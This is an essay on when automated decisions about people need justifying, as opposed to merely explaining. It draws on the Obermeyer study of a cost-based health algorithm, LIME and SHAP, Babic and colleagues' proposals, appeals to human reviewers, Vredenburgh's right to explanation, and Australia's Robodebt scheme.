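# When AI decisions should have to be justified

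## What a justification is and how it differs from an explanation

AI systems now help decide who gets a loan, a job, a welfare payment or an organ transplant. Someone who loses out may want an explanation, which is an account of how the decision came about. Or they may want a justification, which gives reasons in the decision's favour to show that it was acceptable. People easily confuse the two, since someone who asks "why?" may want either. An algorithm that American health systems use to select patients for extra care shows how much the two can differ.

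The extra care comes through "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and additional appointment slots. The programmes are expensive, so health systems rely on commercial software to pick the patients. Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one widely used product. They had access that outsiders rarely get to the algorithm's inputs, its outputs and the quantity its developers had chosen to predict, together with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm takes a year of insurance claims (age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race) and predicts what each patient will cost in the following year. It automatically marks patients for enrolment if they score above the 97th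 percentile, and prompts their doctors to consider enrolling them if they score above the 55th.

A patient who missed the cut could be told, truthfully, that last year's claims pointed to a moderate bill this year. That explains the ranking fairly well, but it doesn't answer the patient's real complaint, because the programme is meant for people who need care and spending is only a stand-in for need. Obermeyer and colleagues found that at the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. The score was nearly unbiased as a forecast of cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients generated $1,801 less in spending per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, for reasons that probably include poorer access to care and lower trust in the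 health system. In a simulation that removed the gap in health between Black and White patients with the same score, the Black share of those automatically marked for enrolment rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The manufacturer could have justified predicting costs by arguing that the programme exists partly to save money, that the costliest patients might well benefit most, and that the rest of the industry predicts costs too. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice reasonable on those grounds. But this argument is open to challenge in a way that a description of the computation is not. The researchers replied that care management programmes do not lower total costs and work mainly by preventing acute crises, so a developer could as sensibly predict avoidable hospital costs or illness itself. When they trained algorithms on the different targets, the Black share of the highest-risk group ranged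 from 14.1% for total cost to 26.7% for chronic conditions. The choice of target depends on what the programme is for, which cannot be determined from more detail about the arithmetic. The manufacturer confirmed the bias on its own national data, and a revised target that combined health with cost cut it by 84%.

### Normative and motivating reasons

Philosophers of action mark this difference by distinguishing normative reasons from motivating reasons. A normative reason is, in T. M. Scanlon's phrase, "a consideration that counts in favour of" an action. A motivating reason is the consideration on which the agent acted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason for it, and is also the minister's motivating reason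 if she acts on it. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax to benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The effect on obesity would support the tax just as well, although it would have nothing to do with why she introduced it.

Jonathan Dancy holds that "normative" and "motivating" mark two questions about reasons, whether a reason is a good one and whether it moved the person to act, rather than two kinds of reason. Derek Parfit treats normative reasons as objective and external to the agent, and motivating reasons as tied to the agent's states of mind. The disagreement matters a good deal in the theory of action but little here, since on either view a true account of what moved someone to act can leave open whether they should have done it.

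*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu 2026) applies the distinction to algorithms. It argues that people affected by automated decisions have a claim to normative reasons, and that the long effort to extract something like motivating reasons from software has been a mistake. "Motivating" is a loose word for software. The Stanford Encyclopedia separates out explanatory reasons, which account for an action without being what the agent acted on: Othello kills Desdemona over her supposed infidelity, but his belief in it explains the killing. A cost-prediction model does not act on considerations. Past claims explain its scores the way air pressure explains the weather. The developers who decided to predict cost did have motivating reasons, and a hospital could ask for them, but the answer would not show that cost was the right thing to predict.

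Courts have long separated justification from explanation. A trial judge writes an opinion that gives reasons for the ruling. In American federal practice, as Babic and colleagues describe it, an appeal court generally accepts the trial court's findings of fact, then asks whether the judge made legal errors and whether the stated reasons hold up. The appeal judges may suspect that a trial judge who used to be a prosecutor leans towards the police, but this does not matter legally because they are reviewing the opinion, not the judge's psychology. Several sound lines of reasoning can lead to the same ruling, and judges may not know what led them to theirs.

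American law protects officials from the same kind of probing. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), a dispute over the rates that livestock market agencies could charge, a lower court had let the agencies question the Secretary of Agriculture about how he reached his conclusions, including how thoroughly he had studied the record and what he had discussed with subordinates. The Supreme Court held that the questioning was improper.

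The analogy has limits, and some of them count against the use that Babic and colleagues make of it. They concede that evidence of a bribe would be relevant on appeal. In *Morgan* too, the Court considered a charge of bias against the Secretary before rejecting it. So reviewers may set motives aside only while they can presume good faith. It is not obvious what should replace that presumption for a statistical model, which can go wrong without anyone acting in bad faith. Babic and colleagues themselves point out another limit, which is that an appeal reviews a justification somebody has already written. The patient whom the health-care algorithm ranked too low had received only a score and so had no written opinion to appeal.

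### What explanation tools supply

Most technical work on opaque models has gone into post hoc explanation, which produces an account of a finished model's output. Two of the best-known methods are LIME and SHAP. If a complex model refuses Steve a loan, LIME builds a much simpler linear model that also refuses him and reports its weights. Steve might learn, for example, that a somewhat higher income would have got him the loan. Another applicant would get different weights, because the simple model approximates the complex one only near Steve's case. SHAP uses a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors. Babic and colleagues give the example of a shared taxi that costs $20. Alice adds $10 to the fare if she books first and $5 if she joins Bob, so her share is the average, $7.50, and Bob's is $12.50. SHAP treats the model's inputs as the passengers and the prediction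 as the fare. Babic and colleagues object that both methods rationalise an output without revealing the model's inner workings, which would make them doubtful even as explanations. But even if they worked perfectly, Steve would learn only how much his income and debts each contributed to the refusal, not whether a lender ought to weigh them that way or whether the refusal was fair. Similarly, a flawless SHAP report on the health-care algorithm would have listed past costs and diagnoses, but it would not have shown whether predicted spending is a fair basis for rationing nurses.

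Babic and colleagues go further and argue that explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting a system. They imagine a simple, fully transparent procedure for managing an organ queue that uses sensible factors but also marks down anyone who drives a red sports car. Explanation isn't sufficient here, because people who understood the procedure perfectly would trust it less. They cite paracetamol to show that explanation isn't necessary either, since doctors prescribe it because of long experience, although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain.

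The sports car example is convincing, but paracetamol is a less convincing model for decisions about people, because whether a decision was justified often depends on how it came about. In one of their own cases, a hospital in a flu outbreak treats the sickest first, and Black patients turn out to be four times as likely as White patients to be refused. The rule is still justified if the White patients really are sicker, but it may not be if the hospital's measure of sickness misses illness in Black patients. Finding out which is true requires an explanation. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, therefore want justifications and explanations given together, with a statement of the goals and values behind a system and a factual record to show that it kept to them. This seems the better view. Obermeyer and colleagues could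 see from health records alone that the scores did not match how ill patients were, but they needed to know what the algorithm predicted before they could say why or propose a repair.

### Rules, single decisions and requests

A justification can address one decision or the rule behind it. Kolářová and Schmude call these local and global justifications. Having one does not guarantee the other. A hospital could apply the cost rule without error and show each patient that their score was correct, even though the rule itself was indefensible. A good rule can also produce a bad decision when someone enters the wrong diagnosis.

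Justifying a rule also means looking at it over time. Babic and colleagues continue the flu case by supposing that the hospital, embarrassed by the racial imbalance, switches halfway through from treating the sickest to treating the poorest. The final list of treated patients might look balanced, but patients turned away under the old rule could fairly ask why it changed. The hospital would owe them a reason for the switch as well as its reasons for each rule. Babic and colleagues leave open whether a justification should rest on the process, the pattern of outcomes or both, and they expect the answer to differ between fields.

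Anyone who requires justifications must also decide when they are due. Babic and colleagues describe a range from systems such as automated trading, where giving reasons for each prediction would make no sense, to sensitive decisions about scarce resources, where a person might claim reasons as a right. For much of the range in between, they suggest something like an appeals system, in which people can apply for a justification but do not receive one automatically. The choice between "always" and "on request" makes a practical difference mostly for single decisions, because an institution can write and publish its defence of a rule once, whereas the number of individual justifications grows with the number of people.

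Giving reasons only on request saves work, but the reasons then reach only people who know they can ask and have the energy to do so. Kolářová and Schmude cite the cookie notices brought about by European data protection law as an example of how people tend to dismiss a right that depends on their own vigilance and is hard to use. A rule that requires justifications only on request must therefore make them simple to request.

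### Who the reasons are for

Whether a justification is adequate depends partly on who receives it. The decision subject, the person the system decides about, has to choose whether to accept the result or contest it, either in court or less formally. A page of plain argument may help more with that choice than a technical report. Kolářová and Schmude mock up two such pages for a system that the Austrian employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' chances of finding work. One sets out considerations on each side of whether a misclassification could harm the people rated. The other lists the ethical principles that the agency gave for the system, and Kolářová and Schmude suggest a companion sheet on whether the system meets them in practice.

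A court or regulator needs more than this, because it has to decide whether the institution's reasons are true as well as whether they are good. The health-care case shows why this job cannot be left to decision subjects alone. No Black patient could have discovered the bias from their own score, even if the hospital had been completely candid about it. Researchers found it only by comparing the records of almost 50,000 people. Audits, which check a system's results over many decisions, can show that a justification that sounds fine in each single case is false of the system as a whole. Kolářová and Schmude say that governing institutions, rather than the individuals they govern, should be responsible for judging whether automated decisions are legitimate.

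The public is involved earlier, ideally before anyone has used the system. It is concerned with the rule and its aims, including whether to automate the decision at all. Kolářová and Schmude describe a 2019 project in which researchers worked with a local community to design an algorithm for distributing donated food. Participants could choose which values to prioritize, including access to food, income and travel time. Taking part made them more willing to accept decisions that sent a donation elsewhere. Their acceptance doesn't show that the decisions were right, but it does suggest that people can engage with the reasons for a rule without understanding the software that applies it.

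Justifying a decision takes effort. Someone has to find out how the system behaves, work out what can be said in its favor, check that this is true, and put it in a form that a jobseeker or a judge can use. Babic and colleagues want much more of this work done and doubt that machines should do it, but they do not think every automated decision calls for it. They observe that a policy designer or a community has to settle when justifications are due before anyone can usefully ask how to produce them or which ones are good. That leaves the question of what makes it obligatory to justify a particular decision.

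## The view that severe, sensitive and scarce-resource decisions need justifying

Babic and colleagues propose four kinds of decision that may need justifying. They find the case most compelling for sensitive decisions and for decisions that share out something scarce, such as medical care or government contracts. They also include automated decisions that substantially change who bears burdens and who gets benefits, such as automated legal judgments, and decisions with very severe consequences, such as those that AI systems make on the battlefield. They say the list began as an "intuition" for which they then looked for reasons, and they do not claim to have found them all.

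A patient whom software puts near the bottom of a queue for a kidney seems to have a claim to reasons that someone with a poor film recommendation lacks. But a rule based on this intuition must specify which decisions it covers, and Babic and colleagues describe them inconsistently. They first say that a person might claim reasons as a right for sensitive individual decisions that distribute scarce resources, which is a single class. In the next paragraph, they list sensitive decisions and scarce-resource decisions separately. The difference matters for a model like the one that Stanford researchers built to predict which patients will die within three to twelve months. Few predictions are more sensitive, but giving one patient a forecast takes nothing away from another, so the model falls outside the single class and inside the longer list. They probably mean the longer list, because a battlefield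 decision need not distribute anything scarce either.

These contexts are the top level of the range described earlier, where a person may have a right to reasons. The next level is justification on request, and the lowest covers systems such as automated trading, where nobody has to justify single predictions. Elsewhere, Babic and colleagues write that a right to justification is what matters to the subjects of *all* algorithmic decisions, including those about jobs, loans and social care. The two statements are consistent if somebody must be able to justify every decision about a person, and the levels determine only when somebody has to write the justification down and hand it over. This is the most defensible version of the view because it requires good reasons for every such decision but reserves the work of stating them for the cases that need it most.

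The volume of trades is a practical obstacle to justifying each one, especially for Babic and colleagues, on whose view every justification takes human time. But volume cannot be the whole reason for putting trading at the bottom level. Software at a welfare agency might also decide more cases than the staff could write up, and a claimant who loses a payment is no better off because the system is fast. A better reason is that a single trade usually has no decision subject, since nobody applied for anything and was turned down. If the exemption rests on that reason, decisions about people stay off the bottom level however many of them there are.

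### Humans on appeal

The middle level resembles an earlier proposal by two of the same scholars. In *How AI can learn from the law*, Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023) suggest that the software should decide first and a human should step in only when someone affected by the decision asks. That person could be a patient, a relative, a doctor or an insurer. Organisations that want a human in the loop usually have someone check every output instead.

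Involving humans only on appeal costs less, since most people will not appeal. Cohen and colleagues also argue that human checkers can make first-stage decisions worse, because they are less consistent than algorithms and may bring in biased information. Human review is more useful on appeal, because the person appealing may know a fact that the software cannot take into account. Psychologists call such facts "broken-leg cues", after Paul Meehl's example in which a statistical model predicts that a professor will go to the cinema, but the professor has just broken a leg. Similarly, a kidney-allocation algorithm may be right to count the distance between donor and recipient, but a reviewer might make an exception for a patient in Hawaii, which is far from the mainland. Appeals also give people a voice and leave room for moral judgement, and developers can learn from them which variables their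 model lacks.

Cohen and colleagues would have reviewers follow American appeal courts, which defer to the trial judge on some questions and look at others afresh. When software decides whether a spot on an X-ray needs another look, it may well be more accurate than the reviewers, so they should overturn it only for clear error, but they should decide from scratch whether the model is unfair. Reviewers could also hear similar cases together, which might expose a bias like the one in the health-care algorithm that ranked patients by cost. To limit the number of appeals, a panel could choose which ones to hear or charge a fee. Free "appeal assistants" could help poor patients who would otherwise be shut out, much as public defenders help people accused of crimes. It is uncertain how well any of this would work, and Cohen and colleagues say that there is little direct evidence comparing the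 different ways of involving humans.

One of their examples shows an advantage that requests have over any list of decision types. Fertility clinics can use software to rank embryos for implantation. A young patient who can afford another cycle may be content to let the software decide. An older patient, or one who cannot pay for a second attempt, may want an embryologist to check the ranking, because accepting it could mean never having a child. The patients know how different their stakes are, but a rule based on decision types would treat them alike.

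An appeal does not replace a justification, because people can hardly tell whether to appeal until they have seen some reasons. This helps to reconcile the two proposals, which seem to conflict. Cohen and colleagues think appeals are particularly useful for organs, ventilators, vaccines and hospital beds, which economists call rival goods because one person's use prevents another's. Babic and colleagues put decisions about scarce medical care at the top level, where nobody should have to ask for a justification. A hospital could do both by giving reasons to every patient it turns down and a fresh human decision to those who then appeal. Charging for the appeal might be acceptable, but charging for the reasons would be hard to defend if patients have a right to them.

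### The reasons behind the list

Babic and colleagues give three reasons for requiring justifications. The first is that justifications check power. A hospital that has to say "we treated the poorest patients first" commits itself to a claim, and others can ask whether that was right. Criminal trials work similarly: because the prosecution bears the burden of proof, the state has to say what the defendant did and how it amounts to the crime charged. Even when decision-makers invent their reasons, they give others a statement to compare with the record, which a bare score does not.

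The second reason is that having to justify a decision makes people stop and think. Babic and colleagues accept that software may not need such a pause, but say that society does. The racial gap in the flu case, for instance, might lead people to reconsider the rule of treating the sickest first. This is a good argument for justifying the rule in public, alongside an audit. It supports giving reasons for individual decisions only indirectly, since no single letter to a patient would reveal the gap.

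The third reason is respect for the person who loses out, and it does support individual justifications. Babic and colleagues suggest that giving a patient a "morally sensible story" about why they were refused care is a speech act, something a person does by saying something, as when an employee resigns with the words "I quit". Giving the story affirms the patient's dignity and autonomy. It would have this value even if it didn't improve the decision, restrain the hospital or help the patient get a different result.

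Babic and colleagues also consider and reject the rationale that justifications keep the public quiet. They would reconsider a requirement if the best thing to say for it were that it works as an "opiate for the masses". But a patient might not be able to tell a letter written out of respect from one written to placate. Either may leave the patient calmer, and neither has to lead to a better decision. The letters differ mainly in whether the reasons are true and whether the hospital would stand by them under challenge. Babic and colleagues come close to this view when they say that a narrative is a worse justification to the extent that it misleads. The argument from respect therefore needs the added premise that giving people reasons respects them only if the reasons are honest and open to testing. It then depends on some of the same scrutiny as the argument from power.

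### How far the reasons reach

Whether requiring reasons has these effects is partly an empirical question. But even if it does, it could have them for almost any decision, so something else must explain why only some decisions carry a duty to give reasons.

In 1993, an English court considered a dental college's challenge to a public funding council's rating of its research. The college's grants depended on the rating, and the council had given no reasons for it. In *Regina v Universities Funding Council ex parte Institute of Dental Surgery*, the judge, Stephen Sedley, observed that giving reasons may concentrate the decision-maker's mind on the right questions, show the recipient that someone has addressed the issues conscientiously, or alert them to a flaw that a court could review. Babic and colleagues offered three very similar reasons three decades later. Research money is scarce too,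 and grants resemble the government contracts on their list. Yet according to Oxford University Press' *Reasons*, the court found no ground for requiring the council to give reasons. Sedley distinguished decisions whose nature and impact routinely call for reasons from those where something further must trigger the duty, such as a result that looks aberrant.

One of Sedley's worries was that it could be artificial to set out the reasons of a group that decided collectively. That is true if the reasons are the considerations that moved each member. The worry has less force against justifications in the present sense, because the council only has to state what counts in favour of the rating, which it can do even if different considerations moved its members. The larger point still holds: showing that reasons do good is not enough to show which decisions require them.

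The case for justifying sensitive decisions rests mainly on respect. A patient who learns they won't get a treatment, or a parent whom an agency judges a risk to a child, has an interest in hearing why, apart from any chance of changing the decision. But a rejected job applicant or a novelist whose book a publisher turns down can feel the same. Babic and colleagues do not define "sensitive", and if it just means that the decision matters a great deal to the person, the list will cover much of private life. A narrower premise would be that withholding reasons is disrespectful when the person had a claim to the good, or at least to fair consideration for it. A hospital patient and a welfare claimant would then qualify, and the novelist probably would not. This premise draws a more useful line than "sensitive", although it leaves open who has a claim to what.

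Scarcity raises the issue of respect in a different way. When there are too few kidneys, even a perfect rule turns away people who need one, and Babic and colleagues think that a justification can acknowledge that their needs may go unmet. Shortages also let whoever controls the supply play favourites, and having to justify decisions can check that power. But both arguments also apply to goods that are not scarce. A lender with plenty of money can refuse a loan out of prejudice, and a person whom an agency wrongly finds ineligible for a benefit goes without it whether or not the budget has run out. Many scarce goods, such as the last seats at a concert, do not seem to call for reasons at all. To show that scarcity itself matters, a defender of the list would need to add that losing an important good *to someone else* gives a person a claim to know why the other came first.

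The case for requiring justification is most straightforward when the consequences are severe. If having to give reasons prevents some bad decisions, it prevents more harm where bad decisions do more harm. Respect for the person affected is a weaker argument in the most extreme cases, since someone killed in a strike cannot receive a justification, and any reasons would have to go to commanders, courts or the public. A harder problem is that criminal juries usually give no reasons for their verdicts, even when they send someone to prison for decades. Lippke, in *The Case for Reasoned Criminal Trial Verdicts*, argues that juries should have to make their reasons public. This would let defendants check that the court had respected their procedural rights, and Lippke also presents it as a condition of legitimate political power and as part of treating each person with equal concern and respect.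 The main objections are that it might interfere with juries' independence and would complicate appeals.

Anyone who thinks severe decisions need justifying has to side with Lippke or explain why juries are different. The most promising explanation is that other safeguards partly make up for the lack of reasons. A jury hears evidence in open court, the defence can contest it, and several people have to agree. If that is why society tolerates unexplained verdicts, then severe decisions need some kind of protection, and reasons become compulsory where the other protections are weak. The case for requiring reasons would be much clearer for a system that recommends prison terms from a defendant's file, with no hearing and no one to persuade, than for a jury. But the argument would also allow an agency to avoid giving reasons by providing a good enough hearing, which is at odds with the argument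 from respect.

### Whether it matters that software decides

The remaining entry, automated decisions that shift burdens and benefits, is the broadest. Tax rules shift burdens and benefits, and so does a human inspector who applies them. All three reasons apply to the inspector as well as to the software, so limiting the entry to automated decisions needs a separate argument.

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues against the popular principle that AI should be "explicable". If Robbins's daughter hits her brother, she has to explain herself, but if she suddenly starts dancing she doesn't, and nobody concludes that children in general must be explicable. Robbins argues that an action needs explaining when it could cause harm, in a broad sense that includes violations of rights, and that the same should apply to decisions, whoever or whatever makes them. By an explanation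 Robbins means the considerations that would let a person judge whether a decision was justified, so the argument is close to one about when decisions need justifying. Babic and colleagues are sympathetic, and describe their own account as a way of doing what Robbins suggests.

A single trigger improves on four contexts by explaining why severe decisions are on the list and providing a principled basis for exceptions. When a bank's software flags a payment as fraudulent, the bank locks the card until the customer confirms the purchase. Robbins sees no need for an explanation here, since a false alarm is merely annoying. The same goes for software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was right 93% of the time, against 73% for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average. Robbins argues that it cannot cause harm, because the operator would have had to catch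 any arrest it misses anyway. But Robbins concedes in a footnote that operators might stop listening for the signs themselves and assume that all is well unless the software objects, in which case the software would cause harm. Whether a type of decision is harmful therefore depends on how people respond to it, so a policy designer who adopts this trigger will need to study systems in use.

Robbins also intends the explanation for a different recipient, the person who uses the system. A doctor, for example, needs it to decide whether to accept or overrule the output. An applicant who learns that they were refused a loan because of a high debt-to-income ratio may be unable to tell whether the ratio justified the refusal, whereas a loan officer could. Robbins allows that applicants should sometimes get explanations too, for other purposes such as contesting a mistake. But a bank could satisfy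 Robbins's principle without telling the applicant anything, and so miss what Babic and colleagues value in addressing the person refused. Harm alone doesn't create a duty to address that person, so their list must rest on respect as well.

The two views differ most on what an institution should do. Robbins argues that institutions should not use opaque machine learning for decisions that require an explanation. To check a model's reasons, people must already know which considerations are acceptable, and if they know that, they could write those considerations into an ordinary program instead. Babic and colleagues reply that people can agree on what should count without knowing how much each thing should count. A law school might decide to look only at college grades and admission test scores, and use machine learning to find the combination that picks out the most talented students. This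 reply works well for a model with two agreed inputs, but less well for one that draws on thousands of details in a medical record, most of which nobody has considered individually. The dispute affects how long the list of decisions that need justifying should be, because on Robbins's view adding a decision to the list rules out using an opaque tool for it, while on the other view someone has to defend the tool.

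There is also a case that the decider matters. Adams (2023), in *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, responds to the common complaint that doctors' minds are black boxes too. Doctors absorb the norms of their profession as they train, so an investigator can often find the reasons for a decision in those norms, even when the doctor cannot state those reasons. A statistical model has no reliable tie to such norms. Adams discusses a model that learned to rate pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. These patients had died less often, but only because hospitals had treated them especially aggressively. A hospital that relied on the model to decide whom to admit might send them home.

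This point is strictly about explaining decisions. It becomes an argument for mandatory justification if we add the premise that accepted practice already has some justification. A doctor who follows the usual guidance can rely on arguments that the profession has made and tested, but a rule that a model has extracted from old records has no such backing until somebody supplies it. This seems to be the best available support for singling out automated decisions. The argument would be weaker for software that only carries out published guidance, and it would also require justification from a doctor who departed from the guidance on a hunch.

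*Beyond Explanation* (2026) gives three other grounds for treating algorithms differently: they make identical decisions across thousands of cases, nobody can cross-examine them, and their exact scores make them easy to test. If an applicant scores 0.73 and the threshold is 0.80, an investigator can vary one input at a time to see what would have changed the result. Ease of testing shows that scrutiny is feasible more than that anyone is entitled to it. The inability to cross-examine an algorithm is a stronger ground, at least where a human official would have had to answer questions. Scale is stronger still, since one bad rule can harm everyone it covers, but a handbook that thousands of benefits clerks must follow can spread the same mistake just as widely. A designer who requires justification for automated decisions because of their scale should require it for the handbook too.

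## The view that power over people who cannot opt out needs justifying

A novelist can try another publisher, but a benefits claimant who needs the money has no other welfare agency to try and has to live with whichever handbook or software the agency uses. Some philosophers think the duty to give reasons comes from this kind of dependence. On their view, an institution has to justify its decisions when it has power over people who cannot reasonably avoid it, whether or not anything is scarce. This would fill a gap in the argument from respect, which needs an account of who has a claim to hear reasons.

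Vredenburgh (2022) gives a detailed version of the argument in *The Right to Explanation*. One of her examples is IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers. The city used the results in deciding whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and the teachers could find nobody to explain it. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher whose colleagues had lost their jobs, asked how officials could justify evaluating people by a measure they could not explain.

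The right that Vredenburgh defends is partly a right to justification. She wants institutions to give "normative explanations", which state a rule and justify it by giving the main reasons in its favour, and "causal explanations", which tell people what generally helps someone to satisfy the rule.

### Informed self-advocacy

Vredenburgh takes from Scanlon the idea that a right limits what decision-makers may do at their own discretion. Such limits are a burden, so anyone who proposes one has to show that it protects an important and widespread interest from a real threat, that nothing else would protect that interest equally well, and that the burden is tolerable. She again follows Scanlon in counting a burden as tolerable if nobody could reasonably reject the arrangement.

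She calls this interest "informed self-advocacy", which combines three abilities. Representation is the ability to tell decision-makers what matters to you and so influence the rules. Agency is the ability to plan around the rules, for instance by spending years qualifying for a job. Accountability is the ability to get mistakes and unfairness corrected afterwards. The abilities depend on one another, since long-term planning has little point if a clerical error can permanently undo the plan. Josef K., who in Kafka's *The Trial* never learns the charge against him, has none of them. He has no say over the law, he cannot obey it because he does not know what it forbids, and he cannot show that he is innocent.

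Vredenburgh argues that people need this protection specifically in hierarchies, where those at the top can set rules, impose penalties and use their discretion unfairly. The people who write the rules also know little about the lives of those subject to them, who in turn know little about the rules. But hierarchies do a lot of good, and protecting self-advocacy costs money. She thinks it is worth the money when the institution is also non-voluntary, meaning that it either exercises coercive or manipulative power that people cannot avoid, or distributes goods that justice requires people to have access to.

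Police forces and tax offices meet the test because they coerce people. Private institutions can meet it through the goods they control. Nobody forces people to have a job, but firms control the chance to save money and contribute to society, and the benefits are so high that staying out is not a real choice. Vredenburgh argues that legitimacy and fairness in institutions like these depend on self-advocacy. Many people think a state may punish someone only if that person had a chance to obey the law. Competition for jobs is fair only if candidates are about equally able to find out what employers want and act on it.

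The test gives a clear answer for the state but a less clear one for business. Applying it requires a theory of which goods matter to justice and a judgement about whether the relevant choice is between employers or between working and not working. A person can easily get over a refusal from one café, but not from all of them. Vredenburgh does not claim that employers owe reasons for most of their decisions, and she leaves open exactly what fairness requires in the economy.

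### Reasons, evidence and cost

Even if self-advocacy matters this much, people might be able to manage it with evidence alone. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs he was qualified for, and every employer turned him down. All the applications involved personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about eighteen months before. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint even though the companies had given no explanation.

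Vredenburgh replies that most applicants don't have a father who is a lawyer. Suppose an applicant learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score. She probably won't know that employers use credit scores as a sign of trustworthiness, or that the scores are a doubtful guide to it. She needs to know why the employer used the score before she can see what is wrong with doing so. This is a good argument for justifications in particular, since she already has a true explanation of the rejection.

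Reasons also help people assess a rule before it is adopted. American agencies that propose a rule publish an explanation of why it is needed, their authority to make it and their reasons, and then invite comments. Vredenburgh imagines the Federal Communications Commission asking the public in 2017, without any such explanation, whether internet providers should have to treat all data equally. Many people would not have understood the question or known what to consider in answering it.

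The cost of explaining decisions is harder to settle. A simple account of a complicated system may be too crude to help anyone, while an accurate one may make sense only to experts. Tailoring an account to each person would solve that problem but be very expensive. Vredenburgh proposes that institutions state their rules and reasons in general terms and provide free experts to help people use the information. Caseworkers used to give this kind of help in Indiana's welfare system. When the state tried to automate its eligibility process, claimants received notices that read "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to call to find out which form or signature was missing.

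As evidence that institutions can afford to give reasons, Vredenburgh also points to existing requirements, such as the American rule that lenders must give the "principal reasons" for refusing credit. This is fair evidence that short statements are affordable, but much weaker evidence that free advocates are, and they would probably account for most of the cost.

Cordasco and Véliz (2026), writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, raise a different objection. An explanation helps with self-advocacy only if it is true and other people can check it. They argue that some decisions require discovering the criteria along the way, and that insisting on checkable explanations would make these decisions worse. For example, a director casting a film may not know what the part needs until the right actor auditions. Cordasco and Véliz conclude that self-advocacy cannot by itself support a general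 right to an explanation, and that where institutions do owe a full explanation, the grounds are legality, fairness or trust. Karlan and Kugelberg go further in *No right to an explanation* and deny that such a right exists in most cases. The objection has less force for taxes, benefits and policing, where the law sets, or should set, the criteria in advance. Since these are also the clearest examples of power that people cannot avoid, the objection narrows Vredenburgh's view more than it defeats it.

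Explanations can also add to an institution's power. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk discusses "counterfactual" explanations, which tell a person what change would have reversed a decision. A child-protection agency that used them might tell parents that to get their child back they must quit alcohol or move to a new home. This would show the parents how to reach their goal, but it would also give the agency control over how they live, without letting them question whether the advice made sense. Vredenburgh's causal explanations describe what usually works for people rather than how one model responds to one person's data, but they too help people follow a rule more than dispute it. Pamuk prefers "system-level justifications", which defend the whole system by standards that citizens have settled politically. If that is right, the abilities that matter most against the state are representation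 and accountability, which call for justifications.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much people can do with a general rule. The government used an automated system to find welfare recipients who had been overpaid. Their entitlement depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the system averaged their annual income over all the fortnights in the year. Suppose a fruit picker earns $26,000 in half a year of work and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging credits her with $1,000 in every fortnight, including the thirteen in which she earned nothing, and the system sends her a notice for a debt she does not owe. Lazar notes in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* that the errors fell disproportionately on people who could least afford them.

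If the fruit picker is told only that her income was too high, she can do little except deny it. If she is also told the averaging rule, she can see the mistake and knows that payslips would prove it. Vredenburgh reports that campaigners who publicised the method helped people to correct false debts, even though those people had no details of how the system had handled their cases. A duty to justify the rule, and not just state it, would have required the government to argue that a yearly average shows what someone earned in a particular fortnight, which is plainly untrue of seasonal workers, and that the law let it demand repayment on that basis.

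Stating reasons might not have stopped the scheme, since officials can publish a bad argument and carry on. Vredenburgh accepts that people cannot use reasons to overturn a decision if they have no way to appeal. An audit that compared a few hundred notices with payslips would also have found the error. But the fruit picker could not order an audit, and she needed to know how to answer her notice.

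### Who can demand the reasons

Vredenburgh focuses on what people can do with reasons once they have them, while Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, focus on how the decider treated the person in reaching the decision. They argue that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about, and that using automated systems sometimes violates these duties. The duties concern both evidence and action. They discuss problems such as ignoring available evidence and relying on evidence that is morally inadmissible. For example, a parole board that adopts a risk score without knowing what went into it cannot tell whether it has overlooked a prisoner's recent efforts to change.

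A board could consider a case properly without explaining its decision. The duty to consider cases properly therefore supports mandatory justification only if we also assume that the prisoner has no other good way of knowing whether the board met it. The duty also seems to apply to institutions that people can avoid, since a small private lender can fail to consider an applicant properly too.

In *The Right to Justification*, the German philosopher Rainer Forst makes justification more fundamental still, arguing that every person has a basic moral right to reasons for the norms and institutions they live under. The reasons must be reciprocal, so that nobody claims a privilege they would deny to others, and general, so that they hold for everyone affected. A benefits claimant does not have to show that the reasons would help her. But because Forst is mainly concerned with norms and institutions,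 his theory gives stronger support to defending a benefits rule publicly than to sending each claimant a letter explaining the decision.

Public-reason theorists, who draw on John Rawls, hold that the state should use coercion only on grounds that citizens with different moral outlooks could reasonably accept. Pamuk names Jocelyn Maclure and Lazar among the philosophers who argue that AI systems need explanations to be democratically legitimate. Lazar's argument overlaps with public reason, but he thinks that having the reasons on the public record, where people can object to them, probably matters more than whether everyone could accept them.

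Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same to you. Those who hold it must not only use it for good ends but also stay within limits, follow public rules, answer for what they do and have the political community's authorisation. The community must be able to check all this, which it can't do unless the powerful can explain their decisions. They therefore owe explanations mainly to the community, and only secondarily to the person who lost out. They must be able to explain any decision if called on, but they need not explain each one as they make it, and an account of the whole system will often be enough.

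Lazar also denies that justification is enough on its own. A good argument for a decision does not show how officials reached it or whether they had the right to make it. A wise and benign dictator might have excellent reasons for every decree, but the citizens would still have a complaint. This seriously challenges Babic and colleagues, who think people's claim is to normative reasons. If power triggers the duty to justify a decision, a statement of reasons has to cover the decider's authority and procedure as well as the merits of the result.

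### Whether automation raises the demand

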